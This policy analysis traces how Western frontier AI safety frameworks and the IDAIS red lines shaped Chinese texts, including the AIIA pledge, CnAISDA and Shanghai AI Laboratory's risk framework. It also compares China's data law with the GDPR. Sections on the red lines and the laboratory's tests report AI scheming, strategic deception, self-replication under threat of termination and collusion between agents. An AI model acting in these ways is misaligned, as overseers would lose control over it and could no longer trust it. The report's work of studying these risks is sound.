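The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where experts, mostly Chinese and Western, agree on joint statements. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023, with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

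The second Dialogue took place in Beijing in March 2024, in partnership with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
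- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The signatories wanted to require developers to prove that their systems would not cross these lines. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic, but do not name them.

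The third Dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, came three months before the companies' pledge. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) turned the red lines into a procedure much like a Western frontier safety framework:

1. Experts set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability suggesting that a model may be close to a red line.
2. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
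3. The developer of a model above them must present a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, before deploying it.
4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, and monitoring continues after release.

The Venice statement says this approach builds on voluntary commitments "such as responsible scaling policies", Anthropic's name for its framework. Twelve experts with posts in China signed the statement, so they had endorsed the Western template before AIIA launched its pledge.

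| Institution | Signed in Beijing, March 2024 | Signed in Venice, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin (deans), Fu Ying (former vice foreign minister) | The same four, He Tianxing (assistant professor) |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi (director of an AI ethics centre) | Zeng Yi |
| BAAI | Huang Tiejun (chairman), Wang Zhongyuan (director), Zhang Hongjiang (founding chairman) | Wang Zhongyuan, Zhang Hongjiang |
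| Peking University | Yang Yaodong (assistant professor) | Yang Yaodong |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None | Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao (research scientists) |
| Zhipu AI | Zhang Peng (chief executive) | Tang Jie (chief scientist) |
| ByteDance | Li Hang (head of research) | None |
| RealAI | Tian Tian (chief executive) | None |
| AsiaInfo | Edward Tian Suning (chairman) | None |

Only two of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, had senior staff among these signatories. Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines in March, and the company agreed to the Seoul commitments in May. ByteDance's head of research was also among the signatories, but the company did not agree to the Seoul commitments. Nobody from CAICT, which drafted the pledge, appears on the organisers' list.

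The pledge adopts neither the red lines nor the Venice procedure, and the July 2025 revision dropped even its reference to "uncontrollable elements". The fourth Dialogue ended in Shanghai the day before the revision was launched, with a statement that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Its participants met executives of Chinese technology companies that week. CAICT had presumably finished the revision by then, but the contrast suggests that these scientists had little say over what AIIA asked of companies.

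### The people who founded CnAISDA

The experts had more success with CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues credit it to "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their position and contacts to turn an idea into policy. Four of those they profile signed both the Beijing and the Venice statements:

- Andrew Yao brings scientific prestige. Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work, and in July 2024 he told a Shanghai conference that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing.
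- Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert committee that called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control, and he co-wrote an article in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Bengio and others.
- Zeng Yi sits on a national AI governance committee. He has also warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction.
- Fu Ying introduced CnAISDA in Paris, although its website does not list her.

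After Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in November 2023, some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted one too. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024, in response to comments by Max Tegmark of MIT. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up their own institutes. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA launched in Paris five months later under a Chinese name that literally translates to the same phrase.

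DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members of the institute: BAAI, CAICT, the China Center for Information Industry Development, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development both belong to the industry ministry. The members include Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation, but not his Beijing safety institute.

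The document CnAISDA presented in Paris contains the clearest evidence that the Dialogues influenced a Chinese text. Several of its phrases closely match wording in the Dialogues' earlier statements.

| Dialogue statement | CnAISDA's English | CnAISDA's Chinese, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing: "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" | "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" | Curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models |
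| Venice: "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" | Further establish scientific consensus on risks and red lines |
| Venice: "testing, research and standards-setting" | "evaluation, research, and standard setting" | Testing and evaluation, research and standard-setting |
| Venice: "set early-warning thresholds" | "set early warning thresholds" | Give early warning |

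In the first two rows, CnAISDA's Chinese text is closer to the Dialogue statement than its English text is, so a translator cannot have created the resemblance. CnAISDA's drafters almost certainly worked from the statements, perhaps from their Chinese versions. They did not borrow everything, as the missing thresholds in the last row show.

There is no comparable match between the Dialogues and the companies' pledge. Singer and colleagues nevertheless count the pledge as a clear victory for the policy entrepreneurs, and they credit groups within CnAISDA with bringing the international conversation into China. This is loosely true, since CAICT, which organised the pledge, is one of those groups. But Singer and colleagues do not show that Yao, Xue, Fu or Zeng worked on the pledge or persuaded CAICT to organise it.

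Xue may have encouraged the general idea of self-regulation by industry. In July 2024 he publicly recommended more of it, along with more investment in safety research. But Chinese associations had been organising self-regulation for two decades, so CAICT had little need for his advice.

### Concordia AI and CAICT

Concordia AI had closer contact with the pledge's organisers. The social enterprise publishes in Chinese and English and arranges meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Its founder, Brian Tse, attended the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the Seoul summit in May 2024.

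In Seoul, Tse told ministers that countries should agree on red lines, test continuously for early warnings, and prepare responses for when a model crosses a risk threshold. He described red lines as risks that may be "intolerable to the international community". The Seoul commitments also use "intolerable" to describe severe risks, though nothing shows that he influenced the companies' text or took the word from it. He also told the ministers about testing in China, and the transcript's notes list CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark as one of the efforts he meant.

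Two months later, Concordia AI held a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One session included Wei Kai, the director of CAICT's AI research institute, and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole presented five good practices for safety evaluation, such as testing how a model responds to hostile users as well as ordinary ones. The two then joined a discussion that Tse moderated. Concordia AI (2024) reports that Wei described CAICT's benchmark as a way to assess "red lines or bottom lines" in AI development and use. He also argued that outside testers provide a public good and can lower the cost of safety for industry.

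A senior CAICT official was discussing safety tests with a representative of the Western labs five months before the pledge. Wei later appeared among the leaders on CnAISDA's website, according to AI Frontiers. But the pledge does not promise outside testing, which Wei had recommended, and no available account says that he helped write it. CAICT also had its own ideas to bring to such meetings, having published a framework for AI security (安全) as early as 2018, according to DigiChina.

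There is a more direct link in March 2024, when Concordia AI and CAICT began collecting frontier safety practices. This work put Concordia AI, a well-informed intermediary, inside AIIA well before the pledge, but it does not show that Concordia AI suggested any of the pledge's wording. If Concordia AI did, the drafters left out the thresholds that Tse had recommended in Seoul.

At the Shanghai forum, Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported investing a third of AI research and development in safety, the same share that the Beijing Dialogue's signatories had requested in March. He was not one of them, so the figure had apparently spread beyond that group. But Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law criticised risk-based governance and said that China was pursuing a values-based strategy.

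Concordia AI also provides much of the English-language evidence on Chinese AI safety, including the only available account of CAICT referring pledge signatories to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. It has detailed knowledge and usually cites Chinese documents, but it has an interest in showing that Chinese institutions take frontier risk seriously and that dialogue works.

The Carnegie researchers are not fully independent of this circle either. Sheehan spoke at the Shanghai forum, and he and Singer have written a paper with Tse. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement. These connections give the researchers access to people outsiders would struggle to interview, but when Carnegie and Concordia AI agree, they may be relying on the same contacts.

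### Experts who worked on both content rules and frontier risk

China Media Project did not name the two scientists who contributed to both the generative AI standard and a paper with Singer and Sheehan, but they are probably Zhao Jing and Jia Kai. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard lists both names among its main drafters, and Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities among its drafting organisations. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) lists a Jing Zhao at Tsinghua's school of public policy and a Kai Jia at Shanghai Jiao Tong's school of international and public affairs. If these are the same people, they are policy scholars more than scientists in the usual English sense.

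The international paper came out in March 2025 and the standard in April, so the two scholars were probably working on both at about the same time. The paper treats AI safety as a problem that countries must solve together. Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng were also among Blomquist's co-authors on the paper. The group was large, and its members did not necessarily agree with every point.

Zhang Linghan and Shanghai AI Laboratory's Wang Yingchun both spoke at Concordia AI's forum and are on the standard's list of drafters. RealAI, whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, also helped draft the standard. ijiwei's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* lists another Beijing signatory, BAAI's Huang Tiejun, as a vice-chairman of that committee. The committee's chairman was a senior official of the national internet emergency response centre,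 which also helped draft the standard.

These overlaps make it harder to infer what 安全 means in the pledge from the people behind it. They also help explain how a Chinese drafter could have known Western ideas without reading any company's framework.

### Chinese contributions to international texts

Ideas also travelled from China to the West. In July 2024, several Chinese institutions published a paper describing AI safety as a global public good, a benefit that every country shares, like a stable climate. Xue Lan led the drafting, according to Singer and colleagues. Two months later he signed the Venice statement, which has the same idea in its title. The paper by Blomquist and colleagues used it again in March 2025. "Global public good" is a common phrase in economics and diplomacy, so the Chinese paper may not have been the source. But given the order of publication and Xue's involvement,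 the Venice group is at least as likely to have taken the idea from China as Chinese experts are to have learned it from the group.

The five red lines are harder to assign to either side. Chinese and Western experts agreed on them together in Beijing, and Tse then recommended them to ministers in Seoul. Thirteen people with posts in China signed them, so they were not simply a Western idea that China imported. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed the fifth Dialogue's statement, on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

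Chinese experts have also contributed to longer documents. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin advised on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, and Ng was one of its writers. Tse co-authored *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford-led paper that cites the Shanghai framework and a CAC document alongside American and European work.

Western experts reversed the usual arrangement by contributing to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference. Zeng led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had also worked on the paper with Singer and Sheehan. Its listed members and contributors include two people from CAICT and staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. In March 2026, Zeng chaired a discussion of another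 report, on frontier AI risks, with more than 50 experts from around the world, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

This later work shows that CAICT and several pledge signatories were in direct contact with Western safety researchers, but it came too late to have influenced the December 2024 text.

### The unknown authors of the pledge

CAICT does not say which staff wrote the pledge or which texts they used, and neither do Concordia AI or Singer and colleagues. An early draft, a list of the AIIA committee members who worked on it, or the companies' comments could show whether a promise came from the Seoul summit, a domestic rule or someone's suggestion at a meeting.

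Among the known contacts, the project with Concordia AI is the most plausible way frontier safety ideas reached the pledge, because it ran through AIIA itself and began before the drafting was complete. Wei's meeting with Meserole is less plausible because it was about evaluation, and most of the pledge concerns other subjects. The Dialogues clearly influenced CnAISDA, but they are the least plausible source for the pledge because no one from CAICT signed their statements and the pledge lacks their most distinctive ideas.

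CAICT may not have needed an intermediary, since its own risk report summarised the Seoul commitments. Personal contacts may therefore explain CAICT's interest in frontier safety better than they explain where it found its wording.

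## Where Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework comes from

The Chinese document closest to a Western frontier safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI and released in July 2025. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, announced it at the Shanghai conference where CAICT presented the revised pledge. *Special Edition* (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter about the conference, describes the framework as "resembling frontier AI safety frameworks globally".

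Its origins are easier to trace than the pledge's, because the laboratory's researchers cite their sources.

### How the framework works

The framework is guidance for developers of general-purpose models. It has six stages:

1. **Identification:** the developer lists the severe risks that a model could pose.
2. **Thresholds:** it decides which outcomes are unacceptable and what would give early warning of them.
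3. **Analysis:** it tests the model for those warning signs.
4. **Evaluation:** it places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. **Mitigation:** it adds safeguards and reassesses the model until the risk is acceptable.
6. **Governance:** it makes people within the company responsible for the process and keeps the process up to date.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published on the AI45Lab website, sorts risks into four domains. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgements. Systemic risks arise when society's institutions are poorly matched to the technology.

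Developers consider three factors, which the laboratory abbreviates to E-T-C, to judge how a risk could become harm. Tse and colleagues define them in their 2026 companion framework for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The deployment environment (E) is the setting a model operates in, including its users, the local rules and any oversight. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. The enabling capability (C) is the ability that makes the harm possible, especially a "bottleneck" ability without which it could not happen.

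The E-T-C analysis helps developers draw red lines and yellow lines. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on tests of 18 models, treats red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete scenarios that could contribute to them. The lines determine a model's zone and what its developer may do.

| Zone | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
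| Green | Deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Deploy it under controlled conditions with stronger safeguards |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

The risk that somebody uses a model to help make a biological weapon, for example, belongs to the misuse domain. The red line is the unacceptable outcome, and the yellow line is a scenario that could lead to it. In one such scenario, the environment might be a public chatbot that doesn't check users' identities, and the threat source might be a person with little laboratory experience. The enabling capability might be skill at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which could make up for the user's inexperience.

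At the analysis stage, the laboratory tested whether models could find such mistakes, what they knew about hazardous biology, and whether they refused to share that knowledge when they should. At the evaluation stage, it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed threat modelling before concluding more.

A developer who treats such a model as yellow has to control access to it. In the framework's second version, published in July 2026, the methods include checking users' identities, restricting what they can send to the model and receive from it, and overseeing where it is deployed. Risk committees and review boards supervise the work, and the developer reassesses the remaining risk.

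### The sources of the red and yellow lines

The laboratory's researchers named the main sources of the framework's red and yellow lines seven months before it appeared. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) take their red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants had agreed on five in Beijing that March. They intend the yellow line "to complement and extend" existing frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Their paper is dated 24 December 2024, the same day seventeen companies signed a pledge that contained no thresholds.

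The passage on yellow lines also follows the Dialogues' Venice statement of September 2024, which two of the paper's four authors, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, had signed. Both texts propose early-warning thresholds, call for scientific consensus on risks and limits, and require only basic testing for models below the thresholds. However, Zhou had already suggested yellow and red lines at a Shanghai conference in July 2024, so the participants in Venice could have taken the idea of a warning line partly from Shanghai.

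Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 report cites 2023 publications by Anthropic and METR in its opening paragraph, along with later ones by OpenAI and Google.

The same report calls red lines "intolerable thresholds", which resembles the language of the Seoul commitments and of the speech that Concordia AI's Brian Tse gave at the Seoul summit. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, so Tse could have introduced the word "intolerable" to the laboratory. But the word is also common in risk management, so the explicit acknowledgment of Anthropic's influence is better evidence of borrowing.

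The phrase "red line" is even less distinctive. Chinese officials often use it, and according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Western safety frameworks usually include red lines at which a developer must pause.

The yellow line also fits Chinese emergency policy. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that frontier safety policies closely match the preventive phases of China's emergency system, and suggests using these policies to prepare for AI emergencies. Xi's call came nine months after Zhou's speech, so it cannot be the source of the yellow line, but it gave Chinese institutions a domestic reason to adopt early-warning thresholds.

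### Stages, zones and threat scenarios

The six stages come from general risk management more than from the AI companies. International standards separate analysing a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often don't make clear what test results imply about the severity and likelihood of harm. The laboratory has a separate stage for judging the results, and its website lists scales for severity and likelihood.

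*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a closer Western model, published five months before the Shanghai framework. It combines AI companies' practices with established risk management, and covers risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. The Shanghai framework has a nearly identical title and much the same sequence, with separate stages for thresholds and evaluation. But the title is simply descriptive, and the sequence could have come directly from the standards, so neither similarity shows that the Shanghai drafters used this paper.

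The zones probably come from engineering safety. Tse and colleagues label them "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable", the names that British safety regulators have long used for three bands of industrial risk.

The E-T-C analysis has a close parallel in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which starts from catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could cause them, and identifies the capabilities that would enable each scenario. It also distinguishes between high-skill and low-skill attackers. These elements correspond to the Shanghai framework's red lines, yellow lines, enabling capabilities and threat sources. This version of Meta's framework is too recent to be the source, although an earlier one could be. Security specialists also use this kind of threat modelling, so the two organisations may have adopted it independently.

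### Risk areas and thresholds compared with Western companies

The July 2025 report covers seven risk areas, five of which correspond to the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists drew up in Beijing. The table compares the risk areas with those red lines and with categories in Western companies' frameworks. The Anthropic categories come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), and the OpenAI categories come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

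| Shanghai risk area | Closest Beijing red line | Closest company category |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Autonomous cyberattacks | OpenAI: cyber offence |
| Biological and chemical risks | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic and OpenAI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Misleading designers or regulators | OpenAI: loss of control |
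| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Self-improvement without approval | Anthropic: AI research and development |
| Self-replication | Copying itself without approval | Anthropic: autonomy |
| Persuasion and manipulation | None | Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation |
| Collusion between AI agents | None | None |

The Beijing red lines match the Shanghai laboratory's risk areas more closely than any single company's list does. Persuasion, which is missing from the Beijing list, may have come from Google DeepMind. The laboratory's report cites a 2024 paper in which Phuong and colleagues at the company tested models for persuasion, cyberattacks and self-proliferation, although the company did not add harmful manipulation to its framework until September 2025.

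Risk areas with similar names can involve different tests. Anthropic's thresholds for AI research concern how much of that research a model can do, while the laboratory tests whether a model secretly pursues a different goal while appearing to follow its developers' goals. Western researchers would usually call this behavior deceptive alignment.

The thresholds also differ. Anthropic's thresholds mark the most risk it will accept under its existing safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute, so they work more like yellow lines than red ones. OpenAI's two levels are closer to Shanghai's yellow and red lines. A model rated "High" could increase severe harm in known ways, while one rated "Critical" could create new kinds of threat. But both companies define their thresholds by what a model can do, whereas Shanghai's red lines are outcomes and its yellow lines also take account of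 who might use the model and where.

METR (2025) lists elements common to Western frameworks, including capability thresholds, safeguards on deployment, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment. The Shanghai framework has counterparts to the thresholds, safeguards and halting conditions. Protecting weights from theft matters less to the many Chinese developers who publish their weights.

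Those developers would also have trouble using the framework's yellow zone, because its identity checks and restrictions on inputs and outputs work only while a developer controls access to a model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep that control by selling access to their best models and keeping the weights private. A framework designed around Chinese practice would probably have started with safeguards for open models, but Concordia AI and Zhipu AI had to write a companion document for open models in 2026. This is good evidence that the drafters adapted a foreign design, although Chinese companies also sell access to some closed models.

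### The AI-45° Law

The most distinctively Chinese element is the "AI-45° Law", which Zhou presented in July 2024. Yang and colleagues explain it by plotting capability against safety on a graph, where progress follows a 45-degree line if both improve at the same rate. They allow some deviation from this line. If capability improves faster than safety, as they think it has, the result is "crippled AI". The red lines lie where capability is high and safety is low.

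The law expresses an ideal but gives no test for when a developer should stop. Yang and colleagues offer no common unit for safety and capability, so nobody could measure the angle. The framework's practical limits are its red and yellow lines, which the researchers credit partly to foreign and international sources. Even their technical programme for following the law draws on the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, an American computer scientist.

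The law fits China's policy slogan of balancing development and safety, which may explain its official appeal. At the July 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the state planning agency, praised it as a leading domestic example of frontier safety thinking. Singer's theory that China gives foreign ideas domestic roots would predict roughly this placement of a home-grown principle above borrowed thresholds. But the laboratory did not hide the borrowing, since its paper setting out the law also names Anthropic.

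### The July 2025 tests

The laboratory tested eight Chinese models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and ten American and European models, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. It tested none of its own models. No model crossed a red line, and the laboratory summarised the other results as follows.

| Risk area | Zones |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
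| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most possibly yellow |
| Collusion | No zone assigned |

Shanghai AI Laboratory did not assign collusion a risk zone because it considers collusion a systemic risk, which researchers cannot judge from a model's capability alone. It also found that newer models were gradually scoring worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

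To compare risk with general ability, the researchers also ran standard tests of skills such as coding and mathematics. They ran most of these on OpenCompass, an open-source platform. They also used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, which they considered especially suitable for agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over several steps.

The laboratory's use of Inspect shows that Chinese and British researchers share methods, which should make it easier for them to check each other's results. It is weaker evidence of where the framework came from, because anyone can use Inspect, and running a test with British software does not require adopting British ideas about which risks matter. The laboratory also used Inspect to test general abilities, which are not themselves risk thresholds.

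### What version 1.5 changed

In February 2026 the laboratory updated the evaluation report but not the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 newer models in five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. Eight were Chinese, now including models from ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu AI. Seven of the 13 had open weights, so the laboratory could test those without their developers' cooperation. The tests are therefore not evidence that any company accepted the framework.

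Several of the new experiments concerned agents:

- **Cyber offence:** the researchers added 17 complex scenarios to their tests of autonomous attacks.
- **Deception:** they found that training data with only 1 to 5 per cent contamination was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas.
- **AI research and development:** they studied agents that pick up unsafe habits as they build up memories and tools, and found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection.
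- **Self-replication:** they tested how agents behave under the threat of termination.

They also observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that taking part did not necessarily make the agents less safe.

The biggest change was that the researchers now tested ways of reducing risk. In one method, an attacking AI and a defending AI compete over repeated rounds to find and fix software flaws. Another cut the effect of manipulation on models' opinions by up to 62 per cent. The report's overview table describes the experiments but no longer assigns zones.

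Liu and colleagues also relied on Western research for some of their concepts. They credit Google with the distinction between AI that helps a human attacker and AI that carries out an attack itself. One of their reasons for the update was METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. This research is better evidence of foreign influence than Inspect is, because it affected what the laboratory measured and when.

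The results of both reports are now dated. In August 2026 Concordia AI, using its own monitoring platform, reported that several models had crossed a "key threshold" and that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

### Whether any company has adopted it

The framework is more specific than the pledge but binds no company. At the July 2025 conference, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The pledge he presented there mentions none of these, while the laboratory's framework has thresholds for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory could publish such thresholds more easily because it was writing guidance for others, whereas the pledge's signatories were making promises about their own products.

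There was little sign of adoption in the first few months. In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that December METR counted twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese. Zhou's Tsinghua University web page lists the evaluation report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". The page does not name the institutions, and a safety institute's use of the report does not commit any developer to the framework.

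Zhipu AI has come closest to adopting the laboratory's framework. In the companion framework of November 2026, Zhipu and Concordia AI use the red and yellow lines and the six stages from the second version. They argue that thresholds should be set at a lower level of capability for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the model. For the same reason, they say developers should test both the original model and what an attacker could achieve by modifying it.

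They also add a fourth factor, societal resilience (R), a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses a threshold when the combined danger from E, T and C exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them. This makes the threshold more realistic but harder to enforce, since a company could always argue that society is resilient enough.

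Tse and colleagues cite Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, as an example of a cautious release. The company said there was a risk of misuse, so it first let selected security partners test the model. It then gave wider access through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This resembles the staged release that the companion recommends for the yellow zone.

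Zhipu AI, a commercial developer, has endorsed the thresholds and released a model in a way compatible with them. But the companion consists of recommendations and contains no promise to hold back a future model. Tse and colleagues also do not report which zone GLM-5.3 was in, so it is unclear whether the thresholds influenced its release.

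## What China's personal data law shows about selective borrowing

Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers named their foreign sources, but AIIA's drafters did not. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is an earlier Chinese text with a well-documented foreign model, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) of 2016. Comparing the two laws shows what good evidence of borrowing looks like and what Chinese drafters change when they borrow.

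### The matching articles

Both laws govern how organisations collect, use and share information about people. The Chinese text below comes from the official gazette of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The gazette also includes the drafters' explanations.

| Subject | GDPR | Chinese law | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable person | Information related to identified or identifiable people, except anonymised information | Very little |
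| Legal bases | Consent, contract, legal duty, vital interests, public tasks, legitimate interests | Consent, contract or staff management, legal duty, emergencies, news reporting, information already public, other cases set by law or regulation | No "legitimate interests" |
| Individual rights | Access, correction, deletion, moving data to another company | The same four | The CAC sets conditions for moving data |
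| Reach abroad | Offering goods or services to people in the EU, monitoring their behaviour there | Providing products or services to people in China, analysing or assessing their behaviour | Other laws can add cases |
| Impact assessments | Before processing likely to pose a high risk | Before listed activities, such as automated decisions, exports and the use of sensitive data | More activities listed |
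| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover | Lower fixed sum, higher percentage |

The articles that apply the law outside China are the best evidence of borrowing. Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels effect to gravity assists*, trace the European version to a 2012 proposal. They searched Chinese legislation for similar phrases and found none before the first draft of the data law in 2020. That absence makes a domestic source unlikely, which resemblance to the European text alone could not do. Liu Junchen, a deputy head of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, also acknowledged the borrowing, telling legislators in October 2020 that this provision drew on the practice of other countries and regions.

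The definition of personal data changed in a similar way. Earlier Chinese laws defined it as information that could identify somebody. Duan, Cai and Hu (2020), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, pointed out that the 2020 draft also covered information that merely relates to a person. For example, a list of purchases might not reveal who made them, but it becomes personal data once a shop connects it to a known customer.

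Other matches are weaker evidence of borrowing from the GDPR in particular. Both laws require organisations to collect no more data than they need and to keep it accurate, but Li and Chen note that many such principles go back to OECD guidelines of 1980 and a Council of Europe convention of 1981. Both laws exempt people handling data for purely personal or household purposes, an idea that Li and Chen trace to a Swedish law of 1982.

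The two laws also show why terms should be compared by their definitions rather than their labels. The Chinese term 个人信息处理者 looks like the GDPR's "processor", which handles data on someone else's behalf. But the Chinese law defines it as whoever decides the purpose and method of processing, so it is equivalent to the GDPR's "controller". The term "capabilities" in the AI pledge has the opposite problem, because it matches the Western texts only in English.

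### What drafters and legislators said about foreign models

Liu said the drafters had combined China's national conditions with international experience. He mentioned the EU, the OECD and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum but did not name the GDPR. He also said that more than 140 countries and regions had data protection laws.

According to the gazette, some legislators, officials, experts and members of the public also suggested adding a right to move personal data between companies, an idea they took from foreign legislation. A legislative committee reported on 17 August 2021, three days before the law passed, that it agreed to add the right.

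In DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021), Zhou Hanhua, a legal scholar who had worked on an expert draft of the law in 2005, said the EU's 1995 data protection directive had been influential and had helped put the subject on China's legislative agenda. He accepted that some provisions of the 2021 draft resembled the GDPR, but said that some in California's privacy law did too. In his view, countries facing the same problems will naturally arrive at similar rules. He also said that some experts trace the European model itself to American principles.

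Zhou's explanation, a form of parallel invention, works well for general duties such as keeping data secure. It works less well for the articles that apply the law abroad, where both the wording and Liu's statement point to a foreign source.

### What the drafters changed

Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so that the person's own interests do not outweigh. A shop might use this basis to check its records for fraud. The Chinese law has no such general basis, so the shop would need consent or one of the listed exceptions. Companies and experts won an exception for managing staff in August 2021, but legislators narrowed it two days later to cases covered by lawful workplace rules and collective contracts. Leaving out legitimate interests makes the law stricter for companies, though the government can create further exceptions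 by regulation.

The Chinese law's list of sensitive data omits political opinions and trade union membership, which the GDPR specially protects. It includes religious belief, biometrics and health, as the GDPR does, and adds financial accounts, people's movements and all data about children under 14. The list is open-ended, so political opinions could still qualify if a leak would endanger someone, but the drafters left that to interpretation.

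China's personal data law requires operators of critical infrastructure, and organisations that handle more personal data than a limit set by the CAC, to store that data in China. They generally need to pass a CAC security assessment before sending it abroad. Other organisations can use certification or a standard contract. Both have European counterparts, but in China the CAC writes both the certification rules and the contract. In May 2021 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, asked the legislature to remove the storage rule because it was inconsistent with the GDPR. Legislators kept the rule, so they knew they were departing from the European model.

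**Enforcement.** EU countries must have independent data protection authorities. In China, the CAC leads enforcement, and other ministries supervise their own fields. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, and NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* lists that office as one of the law's two principal drafters.

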